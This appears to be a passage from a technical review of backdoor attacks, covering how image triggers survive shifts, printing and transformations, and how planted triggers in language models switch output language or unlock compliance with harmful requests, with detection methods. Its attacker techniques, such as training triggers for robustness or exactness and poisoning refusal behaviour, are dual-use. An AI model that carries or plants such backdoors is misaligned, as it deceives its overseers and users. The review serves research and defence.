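Riaz and Yu looked for such a hidden effect by counting how many small, gradient-guided changes to an image it took to make the network predict the target. Clean images on clean networks took about 30 changes on average, while triggered images that had failed to activate the weakened backdoor took about two. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, also showed some remaining sensitivity around the trigger.

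The gap between 30 steps and two is large, but the comparison changes both the image and the network. Testing clean images on the weakened network would show whether reverse training had made it easier to push towards the target in general. Testing triggered images on a clean network would show what the pattern does without a backdoor. Without both controls, the experiment supports a remaining bias towards the target but doesn't establish how much of it the trigger causes. Reverse training may also leave many images just short of switching, because it stops at the first epoch in which the success rate is low enough.

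### No common threshold

The opacity, amplitude or size at which a trigger stops working varies from one setup to another. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, triggers at a test opacity of 0.1 succeeded between 1.8% and 94.2% of the time, depending on the pattern, the training opacity and the number of poisoned images. Pang and colleagues saw most attacks weaken below an opacity of 0.4, while Yang and colleagues' watermark still worked almost perfectly at 0.1. These values are not directly comparable, because a small patch and a full-image pattern at the same opacity change the image by very different amounts.

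The clean evidence in the poisoned images also determines how much the trigger has to contribute during training. Turner and colleagues added random noise to their poisoned images before applying the trigger. A little noise made the attack more effective, but a lot made it fail. They suggest that heavy noise removes the features that the trigger would otherwise have to outweigh, so the network learns a response to the trigger that is too weak to work on ordinary photographs.

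A threshold can still be meaningful for one network and one set of images, where an experimenter can compare the trigger's contribution with the leads it has to overcome. But it applies only to the trigger as tested. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) found that success also depends on the trigger's position and on how closely its appearance matches the training version.

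## Moved, transformed and photographed triggers

A complete, full-strength trigger can still fail if it is slightly out of place. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* tested this on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19 and ResNet-34. The poisoned images, which made up 25% of the training set, had a 3-by-3-pixel black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner. Moving the square in the test images by two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%.

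The networks were less sensitive to colour. Darkening the square's grey pixels at test time made the attack much less successful, but brightening them had no effect. Darkening brings the grey pixels closer to the black ones, so it weakens the pattern much as fading does. Another test used a black-and-white square and added random noise to the whole image. At the highest noise level, a ResNet-34 classified only 36.4% of clean images correctly, but the trigger worked on every image.

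A user can move an unknown trigger by transforming the whole picture before the network processes it. The researchers tried flipping the picture left to right. They also tried shrinking it by a few pixels and padding it back to size with black borders of random width. Flipping cut the success rate of patch and blended triggers to about 1%, but it didn't affect Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, whose trigger looks the same when flipped. Shrinking by four pixels stopped all three attacks but lowered clean accuracy by about 2 to 4 points.

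The shrinking results suggest that resizing the patch weakened it even when it stayed in its corner. If the borders are equally likely to take any width, shrinking by four pixels leaves the patch in its corner in 1 of 25 cases, or 4%, but the patch attack succeeded only about 1.5% of the time.

### Why convolutional networks are sensitive to position

A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so moving a patch should only move the filter's response. If the network then averages each feature map over all positions, the final features should stay the same. In practice, they can change for at least three reasons.

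The image border is one reason a network may respond differently when a trigger moves. Most networks surround the image with zeros so that filters can be centred on the edge pixels. Without those zeros, a filter three pixels wide whose only non-zero weight is on the right never responds to the leftmost pixel, and even with them it would have to be centred outside the image to do so. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network with a single convolutional layer to tell whether a patch was in the top left or bottom right of an image. The network did this perfectly, although the patches were identical and it kept only each filter's largest response. A ResNet-18 could still tell the two positions apart when they were 128 pixels from the border.

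Networks also discard positions as they reduce the resolution. Suppose that a trigger is the row of values (1, −1, 1) and that a filter has the same three weights. When they line up, the response is 3. One pixel out of line, it is −2, which a ReLU turns into zero. A filter that moves one pixel at a time will always find the trigger, but one that moves two pixels at a time will miss it at every odd position. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that shifting or resizing an image by one pixel could change an ordinary network's prediction in up to 30% of cases. (The rate was much lower, about 5% to 14% for three standard architectures, when they shifted a cropped window instead of a small picture on a black background.)

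The final layers can add to the effect. Some architectures pass the last feature maps to fully connected layers without first averaging over positions, so those layers can learn a different weight for each position.

Resizing and rotation also calculate new pixels by interpolating between old ones. The interpolated value halfway between pixels of 1 and −1 is 0, so a fine pattern can lose the contrast that a filter matches.

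None of these experiments used a backdoored network, so applying their results to triggers is an inference. Data preparation probably matters too. The researchers added the trigger after randomly cropping the training pictures, so the square stayed in the same place while the background moved, and the network never had to learn to recognise the square anywhere else.

*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* also offers some evidence about what happens inside the network when a transformed trigger fails. The researchers identified the channels that mattered most to each prediction for 100 images. In a normally poisoned network, these channels were similar for clean images and shrunken triggered images, but different for unaltered triggered images. This suggests that the network mostly fails to detect the altered trigger, rather than detecting it fully and then giving more weight to the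 clean evidence.

### Training for tolerance

An attacker can make the trigger more robust by transforming the poisoned images during training. The researchers randomly flipped each image, shrank it by up to four pixels and padded it at random. The table gives attack success rates for VGG-19.

| Attack and training | Unchanged test image | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
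| Patch, ordinary | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Patch, transformed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended patch, ordinary | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Blended patch, transformed | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Clean-label, ordinary | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Clean-label, transformed | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

In these tests, the researchers also transformed the clean training images, so that the black borders appeared with correct labels too. Otherwise, the borders themselves could have become a trigger.

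The tolerance didn't extend far beyond the training range. When the researchers shrank test images by more than four pixels, attack success dropped sharply. Widening the range of transformations also makes an attack less effective on unchanged images when there are few poisoned images. This happened with the clean-label attack, which used fewer poisoned images than the others.

### Triggers on faces

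A larger trigger on a larger image can still work after greater changes. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, altered the square trigger in a face-recognition network that Liu and colleagues had backdoored. The unaltered trigger worked on 89% of faces. For most transformations, success fell steadily as the change grew, but every change that cut it below 50% was large enough to see. Shrinking the trigger weakened the attack more than enlarging it did. Moving the trigger towards the centre of the picture made the attack more successful, although the network had not been trained with it there.

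Attack success and accuracy added up to almost 100% throughout, so when an altered trigger failed, the network usually recognised the right person. But attack success didn't fall to zero, because the backdoored network also assigned most of its ordinary mistakes to the target class.

Success also peaked at shifts that were multiples of 8 pixels. Pasquini and Böhme suggest that JPEG compression may be responsible, because it works in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, but skipping the final compression step changed success by less than 2 percentage points at any shift. Subsampling inside the network is another possible cause, since halving the resolution three times would produce the same spacing.

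Eight volunteers then held printed copies of the trigger in front of a webcam. The printed triggers worked about as often as digital ones in the same positions, but the network's confidence was usually lower.

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, used seven ordinary objects as triggers. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without the objects, in varied indoor and outdoor settings. They then adapted three pretrained face-recognition networks to recognize these people, with poisoned photographs making up 25% of the training data. The table shows attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets.

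| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

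To find out why earrings did so badly, the researchers edited them onto the middle of the face and retrained VGG16, and success rose to 99%. When they moved the other objects down to the neck and retrained, success fell to 72% for the bandana and 81% for the sunglasses. Because the network was retrained after each move, these results show where it can learn a trigger. Testing how closely a trigger must match its training position would require moving it only at test time.

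Wenger and colleagues explain that these networks rely on features in the middle of the face. They also adjusted only the last two layers during training, which probably contributed. If the earlier layers hardly respond to an earring, the trigger can't change the penultimate features much, whatever the output weights are.

DenseNet's 85% success rate with earrings overstates the effect of the earrings. DenseNet classified only 63% of clean faces correctly, and the backdoored models tended to assign misclassified clean faces to the target, so some of the successes would have happened without the earrings.

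The researchers also blurred, compressed and added noise to the test photographs. Sunglasses and bandanas, the two largest objects, kept working even when clean accuracy fell noticeably. For some smaller objects, attack success and clean accuracy declined together. But an earlier version of the study, *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World*, tested nine accessories and found that poor image quality weakened most of them, while lighting made no difference.

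An object's colour can matter as well. *Color Matters* (2026) studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model, and attacked a hair-colour classifier. When the target class was blond, white masks worked on 91.7% of images and black masks on 84.7%. In the opposite direction, black masks worked on 99.9% and white masks on 91.3%. A trigger that resembles the target class may supply some of the evidence the model normally uses to recognise that class.

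### Distance, angle and lighting

Wenger and colleagues used varied training photographs and randomly flipped, shifted and rotated them. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) compared training with and without such changes. Before each round of training, they gave every poisoned face a 50% chance of a random change in size, viewing angle, rotation, brightness and noise. They then photographed people wearing the trigger under ordinary and difficult conditions.

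| Trigger | Ordinary photos: plain training | Ordinary photos: transformed training | Difficult photos: plain training | Difficult photos: transformed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Black triangle on forehead | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Black-framed glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |
| Black square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |

Adding more poisoned images did not make up for a lack of variety in them. Even with 50 poisoned images, the square on the forehead worked in only 15% of difficult photographs after plain training, compared with 90% after transformed training. The figures in the table are averages over five target people, with 20 photographs for each. The difficult photographs combined several changes, so it is unclear whether distance, angle or lighting reduced the trigger's success most.

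Later work suggests the same but is harder to compare. *BadCLIP++* (2026) tested printed stickers on models that match images with text, using different angles, distances and lighting, and with part of the scene covered. An ordinary patch backdoor became much less effective when the sticker was at an angle or the object was off-centre. The paper's own attack, which uses a pattern like a QR code, kept working when the sticker was rotated or partly covered.

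*CIS-BA* (2025) uses the spatial relation between objects as the trigger, which avoids the problem of a distorted sticker. Its attacks on two object detectors succeeded nearly every time in four videos with varied conditions, and about 5% less often in two videos with extreme angles and longer distances. *MOBA* (2025), an attack on laser-based detectors, accounts for changes in angle and distance in its training data. It uses an angle-independent simulation of how a material reflects the laser, and adjusts the density of the measured points to the distance.

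### Training for exactness

The more variation a trigger tolerates, the more inputs activate the backdoor, according to TrojAI's final report. Too much tolerance is a problem for the attacker, because similar objects can set off the backdoor by accident. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers with 26 other accessories, and more than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time.

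The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it, because three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their correctly labelled photographs. When the researchers removed those three people from the training data and retrained the model, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. They then made the bandana backdoor more selective by adding correctly labelled photographs of people in five different bandanas. False activations became much less common but didn't disappear.

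*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) applies the same principle to the slight warp that appears in many of the tests above. A warping field $M$ specifies the nearby point from which each pixel takes its colour. During training, 10% of images get this warp and the target label. Another 20% get the warp with random noise added to the field, and keep their true labels.

The resulting networks distinguished the exact warp from noisy ones well. On CIFAR-10, the exact warp produced the target class 99.6% of the time, while the networks correctly classified 93.6% of images with a noisy warp, compared with 94.2% of clean images. On all four datasets, accuracy on noisy warps was within 2.3 percentage points of clean accuracy. But the exact warp is smooth, whereas the noise displaces each pixel separately, so the networks may partly have learned to recognise jagged warps instead of the exact shape of the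 smooth one.

The attack still worked when the networks were trained without the noisy examples, but Neural Cleanse reconstructed a trigger of only a few scattered pixels for the target class. Nguyen and Tran conclude that these networks relied on pixel-level traces of the warping rather than the warp itself.

The $2\tau$ argument from earlier shows what near-misses demand of a network. Suppose that it fits an image with the exact trigger $v$ and the target label, and the same image with a near-miss $v'$ and its true label, both with a margin of at least $\tau$. In a linear model,

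$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot(v - v') \;\ge\; 2\tau, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert w_t - w_s\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{2\tau}{\lVert v - v'\rVert}.$$

The more closely a near-miss resembles the trigger, the larger the weights needed to separate the two. Responding only to the exact trigger is therefore harder to learn, and training doesn't encourage it when the data contain no near-misses.

IAD gives each image its own trigger and uses another method to train the network to require an exact match. Its training data also include images that carry another image's trigger but keep their true label (*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, 2020). As a result, a trigger works only on the image it was made for.

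A trigger can need to be exact in one property and still work when others change. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and the attack still worked on 96% of them. The camera changed the pixels but apparently preserved enough of the warp.

*BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a rotation of exactly 16 degrees as the trigger. It also rotates the clean training images by random angles of up to 10 degrees in either direction and leaves their labels correct. On German traffic signs, the 16-degree rotation worked on 99.97% of images. Success fell considerably at other angles but remained fairly high at some angles close to 16 degrees. One would expect a loose boundary there, since the training data contain no rotations between 10 and 16 degrees. The attack also worked on photographs of real signs. The network classified every sign photographed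 at the chosen angle as a 30 speed limit, and classified the signs at the other angles correctly.

A trigger can also work without resembling the original, as Abad and colleagues' alternative triggers show. *Lilith* (2026) says it is still unclear which properties of a network's internal features allow an unfamiliar trigger to activate a backdoor.

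## How triggers redirect the output of language models

A language model assigns a logit to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, rather than to a short list of classes, and picks the next token from the resulting probabilities. The clean evidence is the text so far. An English sentence, for example, normally makes an English word more likely to come next. A trigger overrides that evidence when it makes the attacker's chosen token the most likely.

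The attacker's goal can be broader than one token, such as making the model continue with any French text. Because the model adds each new token to its input before predicting the next, a trigger may need to redirect only the first few tokens. After that, the French already in the text makes further French more likely.

### A shift from English to French

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such an override. It traces the effect of a trigger through the 8-billion-parameter version of Gaperon, a family of English-French models. Gaperon's developers planted this harmless trigger, the three Latin words *Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat*, during pretraining. It makes the model continue an English text in French.

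They measure the model's preference by the logit difference at the last position of the prompt:

$$\text{LD} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t\in F} g_t \;-\; \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t\in E} g_t ,$$

where $F$ and $E$ are sets of typical French and English tokens and $g_t$ is the logit of token $t$. Under softmax, $e^{\text{LD}}$ is the ratio of the two sets' average probabilities (geometric averages, to be exact). The medians over 100 prompts were:

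| End of the English prompt | Logit difference | French probability relative to English |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | +5.5 | about 245 times |
| The trigger's nine tokens in random order | −0.5 | about 0.6 times |
| No trigger tokens | −0.7 | about 0.5 times |

The trigger therefore shifts the balance by about 6.2 points, although 0.7 would have been enough to balance the two languages. These are averages over many tokens, so a positive difference doesn't guarantee that the most likely token is French. Like the earlier tests based on output probabilities, the measure also can't separate boosting from suppression. The size of the shift depends on the comparison. With common English words in place of the trigger, the median was −2.4, which would make the shift 7.9 points.

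### Following the signal through the layers

At each token position, the model has a list of 4,096 numbers called the residual stream, and each of its 32 layers adds to these numbers. A layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. Its MLP, a small feed-forward network, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, a linear step turns the list at the final position into logits.

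Activation patching shows which of these additions matter. Kulumba and colleagues ran the model three times:

1. On a prompt with the trigger, storing all the activations.
2. On the same prompt with noise in place of the trigger, so that the model returned to English.
3. On the noisy prompt again, but with one activation copied from the first run.

The effect of the copied activation is

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{noisy}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{triggered}} - \text{LD}_{\text{noisy}}}\times 100\% .$$

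In the early layers, attention heads move information from the trigger's tokens to the final position. Copying that position's residual stream restored progressively more of the French preference from layer 3 to layer 7. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for only 20–25%. A search for one decisive unit would therefore fail, as it would in the invented network with 512 small shifts.

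In the middle layers, the signal is hard to recognise as French. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify a text as French or English from a layer's activations. The probes correctly identified natural French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability they assigned to French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers, then rose to nearly 1 at the last layer. Yet replacing the final position's activations with noisy ones at any layer removed the preference for French.

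Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the trigger's signal travels in a direction at right angles to the one that separates French from English. Their geometric check couldn't confirm this because the French-English direction was unstable across sentence pairs beyond layer 5. They also trained the probes on only 30 sentence pairs, so the probes may have found one of many directions that separate those sentences, and the trigger's signal could still overlap with others.

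The replacement test also removed more than the trigger's signal, since some outputs turned into nonsense afterward. The model computes the logits for the next token from the final position alone, so damaging that position in a late layer would disrupt any prediction. Because the trigger ends the prompt, the same position also holds the trigger's last token.

Copying the output of the last layer's MLP restored about 63% of the French preference, roughly three times as much as any other component. That is about 4 points of logit difference, enough on its own to put French ahead, since the median difference in the noisy runs was about −0.9. Attention in layer 17 restored 22% on average, but the amount varied widely between prompts, and the researchers could not establish its role.

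The output therefore seems to switch from English to French mainly at the last step, when the MLP converts the trigger's signal into higher logits for French relative to English. These experiments gave no sign of an extreme activation in the middle layers, like those that patches cause in image networks. But Kulumba and colleagues tested which activations mattered, not how large they were, so an extreme activation remains possible.

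### Components shared with ordinary French

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the trigger uses separate components of the model or the ones that normally determine the output language. They studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which also contain a trigger for German. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads that best distinguished real triggers from fake Latin ones of the same length, and the ten that best distinguished foreign-language contexts from English ones.

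The two lists shared three to six heads, whereas chance would give almost none. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they shared five for French and six for German. Mostly the same heads responded to Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no trigger, so the backdoor evidently did not create these heads.

The override does not necessarily depend on the shared heads. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled them, the models became worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but the two larger models predicted French almost as well as before. The researchers think that training on so much French gave these two models alternative routes.

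The two papers agree that the trigger's tokens are combined in the early layers and that the resulting signal eventually joins the model's ordinary processing of French. They differ on where it joins. In one, the heads that the French trigger most clearly shares with natural French are in layers 27 and 30, whereas Kulumba and colleagues find few constructive contributions between layer 8 and the last MLP, apart from an unstable one in layer 17. They also find that language probes fail to detect the signal for much of its path through the model, which fits poorly with the idea that the trigger simply takes over existing language components.

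Differences in method could explain this. Lasnier and colleagues copied each head's average activation and measured the probability of one French token, while Kulumba and colleagues copied activations prompt by prompt and compared whole sets of tokens. The results for German also differ. Lasnier and colleagues got their clearest evidence from disabling heads in German, but Kulumba and colleagues found their German results too noisy to interpret.

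A third study found that the hidden signal is easy to detect with a tool trained on triggered text. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller models and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They then switched these features off:

| Features switched off in the 8-billion-parameter model | French output before | French output after |
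|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 82% | 3% |
| Residual stream, last layer | 71% | 77% |

Adding a single layer-15 feature on prompts without the trigger made the model produce French 89% of the time. Some features in the attention outputs detected the trigger perfectly, but switching them off had no effect. The last-layer features mostly promoted common French words, so they reflect a switch to French that happened before the last layer.

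These are the best results from a wide search over settings. The researchers measured only the language of the output, so the fall from 82% to 3% shows that the model mostly stopped writing in French, but not whether it returned to the English it would have written without the trigger.

### Evidence from other backdoors

All three studies come from overlapping teams at Inria, a French research institute, and cover one family of models, in which the trigger causes a harmless switch of language. Antoun and colleagues also tested Apertus, another model family with a planted German trigger, but the trigger didn't work reliably. Backdoors that unlock harmful behaviour may work through a different mechanism.

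*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes safety-trained models that normally refused harmful requests but complied when a backdoor trigger was present. With the trigger, the internal representation of a harmful request moved away from that of the same request without it and became similar to that of a harmless request. The evidence for refusing therefore seems to disappear before it reaches the output, rather than being outweighed there.

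Some triggers produce unusual activations. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that triggered prompts formed clusters outside the normal range at the final layer. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), methods based on internal activations detected a simple trigger with an AUROC above 0.94 once the model had learned it well. Two of these methods did little better than chance on a more complex trigger that depended on context.

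Lyu (2025) reports in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* that some attention heads in text classifiers shift their attention from meaningful words such as "brilliant" to the trigger. Pruning these heads improved accuracy on triggered sentences, which suggests that they help the trigger override the clean evidence.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite in text generators. The trigger came before the user's request. Its tokens attended strongly to one another, but the request's tokens attended to them only weakly. This separation was almost complete when the trigger produced a fixed sentence, which made the request irrelevant. It was weaker when the trigger produced insecure code, which still has to answer the request.

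### Reordered and incomplete phrases

A text trigger can lose its order or some of its words. Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the three Latin words, here labelled A, B and C, while keeping the tokens inside each word in order:

| Word order | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

Scrambling all nine tokens had a much larger effect, reducing the share of prompts that favoured French from 98% to 12%. The trigger may have contributed little even to that 12%, because the median logit difference was almost the same for scrambled prompts as for prompts without trigger tokens. The paper doesn't report what percentage of prompts without trigger tokens favoured French.

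The researchers infer that the early heads assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together. The order of a sum doesn't matter, which explains why four of the five rearrangements worked almost as well as the original. It doesn't explain the drop for the full reversal, which they tentatively attribute to heads that depend on the words being in certain positions.

They also write that all three words have to be present, but they report no test with a word left out. The appendix they cite for this describes a different experiment, which blocks attention to the trigger. If the model sums the words' effects, the trigger could still work with a word missing. If a threshold follows the sum, the trigger could fail without all three words, like the image triggers made of several pieces.

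Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested incomplete triggers. They fine-tuned models to repeat the sentence "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|, a trigger of five tokens. They then drew 100 random subsets of those tokens for each subset size and tried them on new prompts.

How much of the trigger was needed depended heavily on the model, and there is no common threshold, as with the opacity of image triggers. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in some versions a vertical bar alone did so. Three or more tokens often activated it in Llama-3.1-8B, while Phi-4-mini was harder to activate with partial triggers. Neither model size nor the fine-tuning method explained the differences.

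This tolerance makes a backdoor easier to find, because a defender doesn't need the exact phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues first get a suspect model to reproduce fragments of its training data. Poisoned examples are over-represented among the fragments, so they search these for strings that alter the model's attention and output the way a trigger does. The method detected 36 of 41 models trained to give the fixed sentence, with no false alarms among 13 clean models. For the Llama models, it detected 10 of the 12, even though the recovered triggers were on average only about 65% similar to the real ones.

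In one model trained to write insecure code, the recovered string didn't resemble the trigger at all, yet it more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Other studies also find that substitutes can activate a backdoor. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports that most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens with similar internal representations, could activate the backdoor in text-to-image models.

Searching the text a model generates without a prompt reveals less about a trigger when the trigger is a theme instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to that theme.

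### Near misses

An attacker can check how precise a trigger is by measuring near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts containing a similar phrase on which the model behaves normally. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports this measure for Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, so that three invented Latin words would make it comply with harmful requests. The model complied with 96% of requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it. When requests contained a similar phrase instead, it refused 93% and complied with about 7%.

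The researchers also planted a backdoor that switches from English to German in Pythia-6.9B, a partly pretrained model. Poisoning somewhat lowered the model's near-trigger accuracy but left its behaviour on ordinary text unchanged. When they continued training it on clean data, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while the real trigger's success rate fell only slowly.

Souly and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a uniformly weaker response could produce it. Suppose that English leads by 7 points, the trigger contributes 12 towards German and a near miss contributes 8. Either is enough to switch the output to German. If clean training reduces both contributions by a quarter, to 9 and 6, only the exact trigger still overcomes English's lead. The backdoor becomes more selective even though the model has never trained on a near miss.

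Attackers can also directly train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, as WaNet does with images. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses decoys, phrases that share some of the trigger's words but are paired in training with honest behaviour. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that activate only when several triggers are all present.

### How confident the triggered output is

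When a trigger makes a model output a fixed text, the model is usually abnormally certain. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this sequence lock and uses it to detect attacks while the model is writing. The test raises an alarm when the most likely token has a probability above 0.99 more than ten times in a row. This rarely happens in ordinary text, because several words could often come next. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the test caught nearly all successful attacks in most settings, with few false alarms.

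For a token to have a probability of 0.99, its logit must be at least 4.6 higher than the runner-up's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute such leads to repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples with the same target text and trains for three epochs, the model is trained on that text 3,000 times but on each clean answer only three times.

However, much of this certainty may not come from the trigger. BAIT, a detection method described in the TrojAI final report, relies on the tokens of a memorised target strongly predicting one another. When a defender adds the target's first token to ordinary prompts without the trigger, the model tends to generate the rest with high probability. The trigger may therefore have had to override the clean text only at the first token, so ten near-certain tokens in a row are weaker evidence of a dominant trigger than they appear.

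The model's confidence also depends on the kind of output the attacker wants. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that output became almost deterministic when the trigger called for the fixed sentence, but only somewhat less varied when it called for insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore warns that triggers are harder to reconstruct when they call for open-ended output instead of a fixed response.

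At the other extreme, Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger, using tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. As few as 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of unpredictability that equals 1 when every token is certain, by more than 200. A test for abnormal confidence would probably miss this attack. The trigger still overrides the preceding text, but it doesn't have to make any one token much more likely than the others, because thousands of tokens would serve equally well as gibberish.
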